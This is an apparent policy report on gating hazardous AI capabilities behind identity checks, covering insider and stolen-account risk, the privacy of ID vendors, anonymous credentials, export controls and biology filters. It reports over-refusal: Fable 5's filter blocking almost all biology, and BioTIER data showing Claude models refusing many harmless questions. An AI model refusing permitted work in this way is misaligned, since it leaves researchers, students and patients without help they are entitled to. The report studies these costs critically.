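The October version of Anthropic's rules for its cyber programme also lists reasons to refuse organisations with genuine documents. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability, whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and whether anyone could compel the organisation to give up its access. Compulsion doesn't fit neatly among the four failures because it can happen to a firm that is what it claims to be and has honest staff. Anthropic therefore has to judge the laws of the applicant's country as well as the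 applicant.

### Two insiders or a hundred thefts?

Suppose a company has approved 20,000 users, 1 in 10,000 of them is malicious, and thieves take over 0.5% of the accounts each year. The company would have 2 malicious users and 100 stolen accounts a year. With these invented figures, stolen accounts outnumber malicious users 50 to 1, so theft looks like the bigger problem.

That conclusion depends on the thieves' motives. Many would want a free subscription or a payment card and would never ask the model for anything dangerous.

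| Malicious users | Accounts stolen a year | Share of thieves who want the hazardous capability | Malicious insiders | Dangerous thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | All | 2 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 2% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 20 | 2 |

In the first year, dangerous thefts outnumber malicious insiders if the share of thieves who want the capability exceeds the rate of malicious insiders divided by the rate of theft. With the original figures, this threshold is 0.01% divided by 0.5%, or 2%. If hardware keys stopped nine in ten thefts, it would rise to 20%. The threshold falls over time because thefts recur every year, while the number of insiders, initially two, grows only as new people join.

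The table counts attackers but not how much harm each could do. An insider in biology may have years of training and a laboratory, while a thief may have neither. If an insider were ten times as likely to succeed as a thief, the original threshold would also be 20%.

In cybersecurity, account theft is probably a larger problem than misuse by approved users. Criminals can make money directly from a model that writes exploits, so they have a reason to steal gated accounts, and many thieves would use them for harm. In biology, few thieves would be looking for help with a pathogen, and a trained insider is the greater worry.

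Experience with dangerous pathogens gives a rough check on the insider figure. If about 10,000 people have had approval under the Select Agent Program at any one time since 2003, that makes some 200,000 person-years, with no publicly known attack by any of them. When something hasn't happened in a given number of trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3 attacks per 200,000 person-years. At that rate, 20,000 AI users would carry out at most 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years.

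The assumption of 2 insiders isn't far-fetched, but it offers AI companies little reassurance. People in the pathogen programme have passed an FBI assessment and work in supervised laboratories. Many approved AI users have passed no such assessment and work without that supervision, and computer crime tempts far more people than germ warfare does.

### The monitoring that each danger calls for

Unusual logins or a jump in volume, which a company can see without reading prompts, are good signs of a stolen account. The company can then ask the approved person whether the activity was theirs, and an honest customer will want to help. Speed matters most, because if each of the 100 thefts went unnoticed for 30 days, thieves would have 3,000 days of use a year. Alerts that ended each theft within a day would cut that to 100. Since a few answers may be enough for some attackers, a company could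 also suspend the hazardous capability on any new device until the approved person confirms the login.

The same question is useless against an insider, who will answer yes and learn that the company is suspicious. The insider logs in from the usual place on the usual device, so the evidence is in the requests. That evidence may be weak, because someone planning misuse has every reason to declare a purpose that covers the requests. It would be better for a reviewer to ask the person's employer, provided the employer isn't involved.

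The risk from approved users and stolen accounts is a reason to keep some content monitoring after approval, as Anthropic does. Its cyber programme requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support such review, so customers who use Claude through it can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. Where approval unlocks only malware analysis, account theft is the main risk, and a company could rely mostly on monitoring logins, devices and usage volume.

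People inside the gate have also applied for the access, so they can know about the monitoring beforehand and decide whether to accept it.

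## What does identity checking cost in privacy?

Someone who applies for a gated tier gives up privacy before sending a prompt. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects the photo ID and selfie that Anthropic asks for, and OpenAI uses the same vendor. Once approved, the applicant has a verified name attached to an account meant for questions about viruses or hacking. Other users don't have to show ID, but the AI company scans what they type.

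### Where one person's data goes

An identity check produces two pieces of data besides the images of the document and the face. The first is a facial-geometry template, a set of measurements that software takes from the face and compares with the portrait on the document. The second is the result, such as a pass or a confirmation that the user is over 18.

The table shows what happens to these four items when Anthropic checks the identity of a consumer account holder. Its sources are Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and the July 2026 privacy policy, as captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

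| Data | Who holds it | How long | Who could demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the document, with the details on it | Persona | Anthropic decides, and publishes no period | Authorities, from Persona or through Anthropic |
| Selfie photo or video | Persona | As above | As above |
| Facial-geometry template | Not stated, though Anthropic lists it among the data it collects | No published period | Whoever could demand it from its holder |
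| Result of the check | Anthropic keeps a record | No published period | Authorities, from Anthropic |

Anthropic is the data controller, so it sets the rules for how Persona handles the data. Anthropic's staff can open a record on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but the company says it doesn't copy or store the images and won't train models on them.

TechCrunch asked Anthropic when Persona deletes the data, and a spokesperson did not immediately answer (*Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID*, 2026). Roblox, another Persona customer, says it has users' images deleted immediately after processing. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its help page that Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but the current version omits this. The contract may still require deletion, but users can't tell.

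Anthropic's statements about sharing data with the authorities don't quite match either. On the help page, it promises to share identity data beyond its fraud-prevention partners only where valid legal process requires it. Under the July policy, it may share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its own terms. The policy doesn't require a court order in any of these cases. TechCrunch notes that the US government can also seek the data directly from Persona. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a further revision of the policy in September.

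The July changes cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access from a business account has to look in its own contract for the equivalent terms.

OpenAI publishes less. Its guide for business customers, *API Organization Verification*, names no vendor and gives no retention period. Biometric Update reports that individuals who want access to OpenAI's cyber programme go through Persona, and DL News says an OpenAI check usually sends Persona a passport photo, a selfie and a short video of the face. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that Persona could keep face scans for up to three years, and pointed to Persona's public documentation, which describes how a customer can retrieve the details of a checked ID. The documentation is evidence of what the product allows, but not of whether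 OpenAI uses the feature.

By contrast, Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reports that OpenAI learns from its age checks only that the person is an adult. So a company can have a vendor look at a passport and pass on a single fact. Access checks for individuals could work similarly, unless the company wants the name for a list of banned people or for the police.

### Why a company asks

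News reports often treat all these checks as one policy, but the companies have at least four reasons for asking.

- **A gated capability.** Someone applies for looser safeguards, as in the cyber programmes. 
- **Suspected abuse.** When Anthropic's June policy caused alarm, one of its staff said that the change gave a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, a way to appeal. The staff member called it unrelated to the release of Fable and Mythos.
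- **Age.** Since January, OpenAI has estimated users' ages from their behaviour, and an adult whom it mistakes for a minor can correct the error by showing ID.
- **Location and sanctions.** Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, describes a Beijing founder whose access stopped in the week after the new ID rule, though the founder didn't know whether the rule was the cause.

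Anthropic itself blurs the distinction, because its help page lists access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and legal compliance together as reasons for asking users to verify their identity.

The reason for an identity check affects what a person loses by refusing it. An applicant to a gated tier is asking for extra access and can refuse without losing ordinary service. OpenAI, for example, tells organisations that fail its check that they can continue with their existing access. Someone whose account has been flagged may lose it by refusing, so a mistaken flag can leave an innocent person to choose between handing over a passport scan and losing the account.

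Approved people may also have to repeat the check. OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue users because of an error in its verification process and told them to verify again. Members who lose access because of their login settings have to verify their identity again too.

### The objections to Persona

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, for what it called a small number of cases. Users objected to the vendor, Persona. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, and Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to US agencies. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an AI-written summary of one Reddit thread that called the June policy a major betrayal of trust. The thread's participants were self-selected, so the summary shows that some users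 were angry but gives little indication of how many. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had already replied that Thiel is not on the board, gives no advice and has no role in decisions.

Discord, a messaging platform, had the same dispute in February. It tried Persona's age checks on a small number of users, with a promise to delete the data within seven days. Users noticed the Thiel connection, and then a security researcher found that anyone could read the code of one of Persona's websites. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that nearly 2,500 files were accessible and that they described facial-recognition checks against watchlists and screening for politically exposed people.

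The researcher and the company disagree about how bad this was. vmfunc, the researcher's site, describes readable source code on a government-authorised endpoint. Persona (2026) replied that it was still seeking that authorisation, that the domain had never had a federal customer, and that the code contained no customer data or passwords. It says it took the site down within half an hour of learning about the post. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* also reports Persona's denial that it works with federal agencies. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone's passport leaked, but the files do suggest that Persona's product can do more with a face than match it to a document. Discord apologised for not explaining the test and dropped Persona.

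### The documents that did leak

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed data held for its customer support. Discord says about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have 2.1 million IDs and data from 8.4 million support tickets (BeyondMachines, 2025), figures Discord dismissed as part of an extortion attempt. Nobody outside the company has established the true number.

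The affected people had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that a vendor had used the photos in age reviews. Persona was not involved. Discord said the breach was at 5CA, which handled customer support, but 5CA said nobody had compromised its systems. The hackers said they had used a support agent's account, which could be consistent with both statements.

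Even with a careful verification vendor, a company can leak identity documents through its appeals process. Anthropic's staff view records on Persona's platform without copying them, so images don't accumulate in old support tickets. But someone who stole a reviewer's login could still see whatever that reviewer can see.

### Comparing the two intrusions

| | Identity check for a gated tier | Content monitoring of all users |
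|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Applicants, including those the company rejects | Everyone |
| What is sensitive | A verified name tied to research on pathogens or attacks; a face template | Whatever people type, including health, work and relationships |
| Reversibility | Poor: a person can replace a passport but not a face | Better if the company deletes the text quickly; none for what a reader remembers or a thief copies |
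| Chilling effect | Researchers may avoid applying, or avoid a subject | Anyone may avoid asking a private question |

In the worked example earlier in the report, 20,000 of 500 million users had approval, or one in 25,000. Suppose the gate let the company stop storing and reading everyone else's conversations. It would then intrude less overall than monitoring, unless the harm to each approved person was more than 25,000 times the harm monitoring does to each ordinary user. If the gate spared only 1% of ordinary users, that threshold would fall to 250. If it spared nobody, any harm to the approved group would add to the harm from monitoring.

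Harms don't add up this neatly, and a leaked list of people who work on dangerous viruses could put them at risk of blackmail or violence. But the calculation shows that the privacy case for the gate depends on it reducing the scanning of everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI still scan everyone, so the gate currently adds to the loss of privacy.

Some people lose less additional privacy to identity checks than it seems. Anyone who pays by card has already given the company a name. When a firm applies to Anthropic, one administrator shows ID on behalf of up to 75 people. OpenAI similarly lets enterprises go through an organisation-level review instead of individual checks. Applying through an employer exposes the fewest documents of the existing routes.

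The balance reverses if checks spread to all users. The company or a vendor would hold documents for 500 million people, and the company would still have to scan all their conversations, because a passport doesn't show what a request is for. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists easier and more accurate tracking of users' activity among the expected benefits for Anthropic, but users worried about privacy would object to that tracking. Someone asking about an abortion or a violent partner would have to do so under a verified name. Forrester also thinks simple queries don't need strong identity checks, and expects some users to move to other vendors or run their own models.

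Companies already face pressure to check every user. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate way to tell who was foreign, Techzine reports, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A company that had checked every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. Age laws add to this pressure, but OpenAI checks only users whose age is in doubt, which exposes far fewer people than checking everyone.

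### Proving approval without giving a name

An anonymous credential would let a scientist prove that a trusted body has approved them without revealing who they are. It could be built with blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for payments. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes using them to show websites that there is a person behind a visit. For access to hazardous AI capabilities, a university consortium or a biosafety association could issue the credential after checking the scientist's documents once, and the AI company would never see those documents.

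In this toy example, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The scientist's software picks a secret token, 5, and a random number, 2, to disguise it. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer has checked the scientist's documents, so it signs by raising 7 to its secret power, 7⁷, which leaves 28.
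3. The software removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2, and gets 14.
4. The scientist gives the AI company the pair 5 and 14. The company cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5. That matches the token, so the issuer must have signed it.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the company saw 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't link the two pairs, because the 7 could have come from another token with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret power. The signature shows only which key made it, so the issuer would need a separate key for each type of access, such as virology or penetration testing.

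Selective disclosure is a related method for a credential that contains several facts. The issuer signs a scrambled fingerprint of each fact, such as name, birth date, employer and biosafety training, and the holder can reveal the employer and training without the rest. But the signed credential looks the same each time, so two services can tell that they have the same user. Issuing many single-use copies prevents this, though an issuer who colludes with a service can still trace the copies to the holder. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the holder has a valid credential without showing it, would prevent both kinds of tracking.

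The issuer can revoke access by giving out tokens that expire after a week and refusing to renew them for anyone who loses their job or certification. But if the AI company sees misuse, it knows only the token, and the issuer doesn't know who holds that token, so neither can tell whose renewal to refuse.

### What is available now

The European Union is the furthest along. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state has to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds state-issued identification data unique to each person. A verifier can already ask for proof that someone holds this data without asking for a name or birth date. Porcelli lists three remaining obstacles. Different sites can link a credential that is presented plainly, any service that queries the wallet has to register under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, and wallets don't yet limit a person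 to one pseudonym per service. Porcelli's proposal gets around the registration rule by having a single registered issuer query the wallet and hand out blind-signed tokens. The EU's age-verification app already does something similar for age, and in April the European Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of 2026.

Proof that someone is a person, or over 18, does little to help an AI company decide who should get help with hazardous virology. Personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, have the same limit. Each issuer would give every eligible person at most one credential, and the holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. Porcelli describes the idea as a concept with no deployment. A personhood credential would help stop one person from opening thousands of accounts, but the company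 would also need someone to vouch for the user's profession.

Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, tries to fill that gap. Kurz objects to "flat maximum verification", in which a service demands the strongest proof from everyone at sign-up. Under the proposal, people would start with as little as a contact handle and add proof only when they wanted to do something riskier. The system would record what a person has disclosed separately from who confirmed it, so a self-declared employer and an employer confirmed by a public register would count differently. People could use this record across services and borders. An organisation could never have a stronger rating than the people accountable for it, which would make front companies harder to use.

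The system is a design that Kurz compares with the alternatives on paper. It would reduce repeated passport scans, since a researcher approved by one AI company could reuse the proof at another. The privacy drawback is the audit trail, which would record who relied on what, when and under which law each time a service used someone's record. Over the years, it would become a history of every sensitive service the person had approached.

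Anthropic and OpenAI currently require a physical document and don't accept digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, presumably because they trust a physical card in front of a camera more. But a digital ID could reveal a single detail about the user instead of everything on a photographed passport page.

### What if the anonymous user does something terrible?

Anonymity protects an attacker as well as a vaccine designer. With unlinkable tokens, a company could not connect a suspicious question on Monday with another on Thursday. Anthropic and OpenAI store data to find such patterns. The company also could not ban anyone, and the shared list of banned users that Feldman and colleagues proposed would be useless. People could also rent out their credentials with little fear of being identified. Porcelli cites Idena, a scheme whose users rented out the keys they had received for passing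 live tests.

A pseudonym for each service solves part of this. The holder's software would combine a secret with the name of the service, so the same person would always appear to Anthropic as one user, such as user 8812, and to OpenAI as an unrelated one. Anthropic could link user 8812's sessions and ban the account permanently. Nobody could open a second account with the same credential, so the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained about in February would have needed 24,000 credentials.

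The companies lose the ability to follow a person from one service to the next. An attacker could split a project between Anthropic and OpenAI, or move to one after being banned by the other. A company can choose how long pseudonyms last, but if they change every month, bans lapse within a month, and if they never change, each pseudonym gathers a long history that may identify its owner.

Even with perfect cryptography, a payment card, a network address or the work itself can reveal who a user is. If an association has approved forty people to study one family of viruses, and user 8812 pastes in a draft in Dutch about a rare strain, anyone in the field could guess the user's name. Anonymous credentials therefore protect people best in large groups, but access to hazardous capabilities is deliberately limited to a small group.

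### Names in a sealed envelope

In some designs, the user sends an encrypted copy of their name with each session, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the credential. Several bodies hold parts of the decryption key, and the company can learn the name only if enough of them agree that a defined condition has been met, such as a court order or strong evidence of work on a weapon.

Suppose five bodies hold parts of the key and any three can open the envelope. If each has a 2% chance in a given year of being hacked or giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three fail in the same year is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single holder. This assumes the failures are independent. A government with power over all five could make them fail together, so the bodies would have to be in different countries, which would also slow legitimate requests.

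*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer that China has built for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. The system splits the knowledge of who is behind each agent, which keeps the person's name from the businesses the agent deals with. The paper uses it to argue that accountability doesn't have to depend on revealing identity. The split offers much less protection from a state that can order the parts combined.

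Anthropic has a weaker arrangement for its own data. When it trains its safety systems on flagged conversations, it separates them from the user's ID, but its privacy policy allows it to reconnect them to enforce its rules. Because Anthropic holds both the conversations and the IDs and decides when to reconnect them, users can rely only on its assurance that it will do so rarely.

How much delay in learning a user's name is tolerable depends on why the name is needed. The AI company can suspend a pseudonymous account in seconds without knowing the user's name. Police do need the name, and in biology they may need it within hours, because the attacker already has the answers. An employer could hold the name in the meantime. The AI company would have a contract with a laboratory it had checked, the laboratory would know which researcher was behind each pseudonym, and the company would ask for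 a name only when something looked wrong. This arrangement wouldn't help scientists without an employer.

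## Which legitimate researchers are kept out, and who decides?

Identity-verified access can exclude scientists who have no employer to vouch for them. In 2026, though, the filters on public models probably blocked many more researchers than the application process did, because for much of the year most biologists could not apply for verified access.

### How much biology the filters blocked

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. A weaker model answered them instead, whether they came from a virologist or from a patient asking what a blood test meant. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the very broad filter let everyone else use the model while the company worked on a better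 filter, which would otherwise have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they could still block every session in a particular field. If 2% of all sessions are about biology, a filter could stop all of them and add only two percentage points to the average.

To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to teach the classifier what to block. It described harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the version it released on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now help patients with lab results, students with biology courses, and clinicians with more of their work.

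Researchers gained much less. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request was very low-risk. It blocks dual-use requests intentionally, whoever sends them, so it could eliminate false positives and still turn away legitimate toxicologists.

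A filter that judges only the text of a conversation would have trouble telling some ordinary science from an attempt to make a poison. For example, scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic has since extended the restrictions to a cheaper class of model. In late August, it told biologists and chemists that they would have to use its Opus models for now. On 22 September it released Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of chemical and biological risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable. Biologists without approval must therefore use older models for professional work, and the same will probably happen whenever a cheaper model catches up with a gated one.

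| Date in 2026 | What a professional biologist could get from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Almost no biology from Fable 5; a plan to admit select researchers |
| 7 August | Everyday and clinical questions answered by Fable; research requests still rerouted |
| 27 August | The same, except for the first participants in an access programme |
| 22 September | Safeguards as strict as Fable's on the newest Opus model too |
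| 9 November | Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2; Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards |

Biologists as a group therefore waited between three and five months for a programme they could apply to. The programme was still invite-only in early September, and by 9 November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described it as recently expanded. In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but drug designers still have to apply for access.

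### What specialists would let a verified scientist ask

A developer that wants to narrow its filter or decide what approval should unlock needs a list of what is dangerous. BioTIER, the set of test questions with three levels of access, is an attempt by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to write one. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of review.

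Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 public models, from ten developers, every question ten times. They scored each model on the share of the 144 harmless questions it answered and the share of the 398 restricted questions it refused. Restricted questions are those a model shouldn't answer for the general public.

| Model | Restricted questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
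| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first run | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of the first run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The models that refused more of the dangerous questions also refused more of the harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 questions that anyone should be able to ask. Most of those it refused were borderline, such as general questions about virology. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which probably affects students more than people working in labs.

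Gemini's change between the two runs suggests that developers can avoid much of this. In July it refused far more of the restricted questions, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model, but it answered almost as many harmless ones as before.

The scores also show how much a public model has to withhold from scientists when there is no middle tier. BioTIER counts a public model as correct when it refuses the 149 questions that specialists thought verified scientists should be able to ask. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398 restricted questions. Even if all 14 were among those 149, it refused about 135 of them, or 91%. The Claude models in the table came out before Fable 5, whose filter was even broader at launch.

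BioTIER probably makes the line between the groups look sharper than it is. It includes only questions that its reviewers agreed about, so it leaves out the cases on which specialists disagree, which a company's reviewers would face every day. Several AI companies also helped fund the work, though Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in sorting the questions.

The proposed middle tier would also leave out some scientists, because Marshall and colleagues recommend it for verified scientists "with institutional oversight". They acknowledge that the quality of oversight varies. A careful laboratory in a country with no biosafety regulator may have nobody to certify that it is careful.

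### Who has trouble getting through the gate

An independent penetration tester may hold the same certificates as someone at a large firm, but individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. OpenAI has the same restriction, with a few exceptions.

Registering a one-person company may not help, because a firm with none of the credentials that Anthropic recognises needs at least two certified testers. The owner's best chance is to get a newly found flaw credited to the company in the public CVE catalogue, since one recent credit is enough. This is a reasonable test of skill, but it favours people who find flaws in public software over those who mainly test private networks, whose contracts often forbid them to publish.

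In biology, OpenAI accepts only organisations. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in September as a model for "vetted individuals and organizations", but in its November announcement it invited organisations to apply, so it is unclear whether an independent biologist can.

Some real organisations are hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. A start-up has no track record, a laboratory may be in a country whose company register isn't online, and a small institute may not have its own email domain.

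Anthropic's October rules for the cyber programme let the company count an organisation's circumstances against it even if its documents are in order. These circumstances include exposure to compulsion and having mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The concern about compulsion is reasonable, since even an honest firm can't refuse a lawful order from its own government. But researchers can't change their country's laws, and most governments have some power to compel companies. Applicants have little way to find out how much weight Anthropic gives to differences between countries' powers, though this matters a great deal to them.

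The ground for refusal concerning military customers would cover both a contractor that breaks into foreign networks and one that only protects a navy's payroll system. Anthropic lists its grounds as things it considers, so it might not refuse either contractor, but neither could predict its decision.

Students mostly depend on someone else for access. Only the head of a laboratory can register for Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, so a doctoral student whose supervisor isn't interested can't join. Company employees similarly depend on an administrator.

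Applicants also have to repeat the process for each company. A security practitioner writing on bubbles.town had enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme and then had to apply separately to Anthropic's, which the writer describes as similar. This is a nuisance for a firm with a compliance department, but it takes someone working alone away from paid work.

Eligibility rules show who can't apply, but not how many honest applicants a company rejects or how long they wait. Anthropic's targets for answering cyber applications don't show how long its reviews take. To judge whether scientists in poorer countries are treated fairly, one would need to compare approval rates and actual waiting times for similar applicants from different countries.

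The best-documented exclusion by country in 2026 resulted from a US government order, not from a lack of documents.

### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The US government had imposed export controls that, according to DIGIT, required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. ERP Today ties the controls to concerns about cybersecurity. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) also mentions a report by Amazon about the models' safeguards.

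The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable came back worldwide, but Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting others. Project Glasswing members outside the US who had used the earlier Mythos Preview had to wait for its successors because of their location.

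Techzine explained the withdrawal by saying that Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign. People sometimes take this as an argument for checking everyone's identity. Whether the withdrawal was unavoidable depends on the type of customer.

| Customer | What Anthropic probably knew | Could it have kept serving them? |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a free plan | An email address and a rough location | No |
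| Person paying by card | A name and a billing country | No, because neither shows nationality |
| US company whose own staff use the model | The company's legal identity | Possibly, if the company confirmed who was using it |
| US company that builds the model into a public website | The company, but not the website's visitors | No |
| US member of Project Glasswing | A contract with a known security team | Probably, within days |

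The explanation holds for the general public. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French engineer living in Boston and cut off an American travelling in Paris. Anthropic had begun to check some users' identities in April, but an identity check doesn't necessarily establish nationality. Most US driving licences don't show citizenship, and many Americans have no passport. Even a passport may not be enough, because ordinary US export rules don't treat a foreign citizen with permanent residence as a foreign person. If the June order used the same definition, a Brazilian passport would not have shown whether its holder counted as one.

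The explanation is weaker for US companies. They already record whether each employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visa holder, because US law makes employers check the right to work. Defence contractors routinely keep controlled information away from foreign staff. Anthropic could have asked its US business customers to limit access to permitted employees and to confirm in writing that they had. This would have taken time to arrange, and Anthropic would have been relying on customers' word when a mistake could break the law. Eighteen days looks like enough time to arrange it with at least the Glasswing members, unless the order ruled out this approach.

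The withdrawal was probably unavoidable on 12 June, but avoidable for some customers a week or two later. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have collected everyone's nationality beforehand. Doing so would have spared Americans, but everyone else, including foreign scientists, would still have lost access for the same 18 days. The list would also have made the next order of this kind easy to carry out. And American customers would have had less reason to complain, when their complaints may have helped to end the controls.

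The episode is a warning about gated tiers too. Approval from the company doesn't protect a foreign researcher from the company's government.

### Who decides, and who hears an appeal

The most important decision is where to set the filter, not whether to approve any one applicant. When Anthropic moved its biology filter in August, it gave more people access to Fable's help in one day than a verification programme could process in months. The company consulted outside experts, but it chose them and made the final decision. Patients and students have no say except by complaining.

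The companies also have discretion over individual applicants. Private companies choose their customers all the time, but a refusal would matter more here than it does for a word processor if a gated model becomes a standard instrument in virology. It could slow a scientist's career, and the scientist may have only one or two other suppliers to try.

The US government helps decide who gets access to the strongest models. It reviews applications to Anthropic's highest cyber tier jointly with the company, and it partnered with Anthropic to set up the company's life-sciences programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported at the June launch that access to Mythos would widen in coordination with the government, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that there was no clear timeline for letting in more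 vetted users.

A government can have information that a company lacks, such as intelligence about front organisations. But a laboratory outside the United States that wants the best biology model now depends on a decision influenced by a foreign government. If it is refused, it may not learn whether the company or the government objected.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects for its middle cyber tier can apply again, users whose accounts it has flagged can appeal by showing identification, and OpenAI's business customers can contest an alert by sending in their text. In each case, the company that made the decision also reviews the challenge. Applying again helps someone who forgot a document, but not someone whom the company considers too great a risk because of their government.

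### Would wider access mean weaker vetting?

Defenders of strict gates argue that any extra route to access is also open to attackers. If a company accepts researchers who have no institution, attackers will claim to be independent researchers. This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some ways of widening access than to others.

Narrowing the public filter lets scientists ask more harmless questions without having to prove anything or get approval, and leaves companies with fewer applications to review. The August update did this by removing blocks on questions that Anthropic considers harmless. BioTIER could help companies go further by showing them which harmless questions their models still refuse. Outsiders can check this too, and Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker of models' refusals for that purpose.

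For people who do need approval, a company can accept other kinds of evidence without accepting weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 applicants is malicious, and that 80% of honest applicants and 4% of malicious ones can get an institutional reference. About 1 in 20,000 of the people admitted with a reference will be malicious. Suppose the company then adds a route for people without an institution, who must name two established scientists who know their work and will speak to a reviewer. If 60% of honest applicants and 3% of malicious ones can do that, the share of admitted people who are malicious is the same, about 1 in 20,000.

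The value of evidence depends on how much harder it is for a dishonest applicant to get than for an honest one. In both cases here, it is 20 times harder. An employer's name is a convenient proxy for this difference, but an AI company that accepts nothing else turns away honest applicants without making the approved group any safer.

The objection still has some force, because admitting twice as many people lets in twice as many attackers even if the proportion of attackers stays the same. Calling referees also takes far more staff time than checking a company register, and a tired reviewer may start to accept poor answers. The case for widening access is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders anywhere can fix flaws that affect everyone, than in the most dangerous parts of virology, where a single mistake could kill many people.

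*Know Your Scientist* proposes that institutions vouch for researchers, which has the advantage that the person vouching knows the work. Of the possible remedies, this one does the least for people without an institution, unless a larger one agrees to sponsor them. A university has little to gain by sponsoring a stranger and could lose its own access if the stranger misbehaves.

Research foundations may be better placed to do this. Their reviewers have read the proposal and know who will do the work, and the foundations fund people whose employers are little known. Anthropic already has relationships with some of them. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups in a programme that gives scientists free use of Claude. The partnership is financial so far, but a foundation's grant could also count as evidence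 of purpose in an application to the life-sciences programme, much as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework accepts grant documents for its riskiest tools.

Subsidies alone don't solve the problem. In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places for a year, along with credits worth up to $50,000 per project for which any researcher could apply. That removes an obstacle for poor laboratories, but a virologist with a free place faces the same filter as one who pays, and biologists on the plan were limited to Opus models. Under the programme's official rules, Anthropic also awards the credits at its sole discretion, so it can refuse a laboratory the subsidy as well as access.

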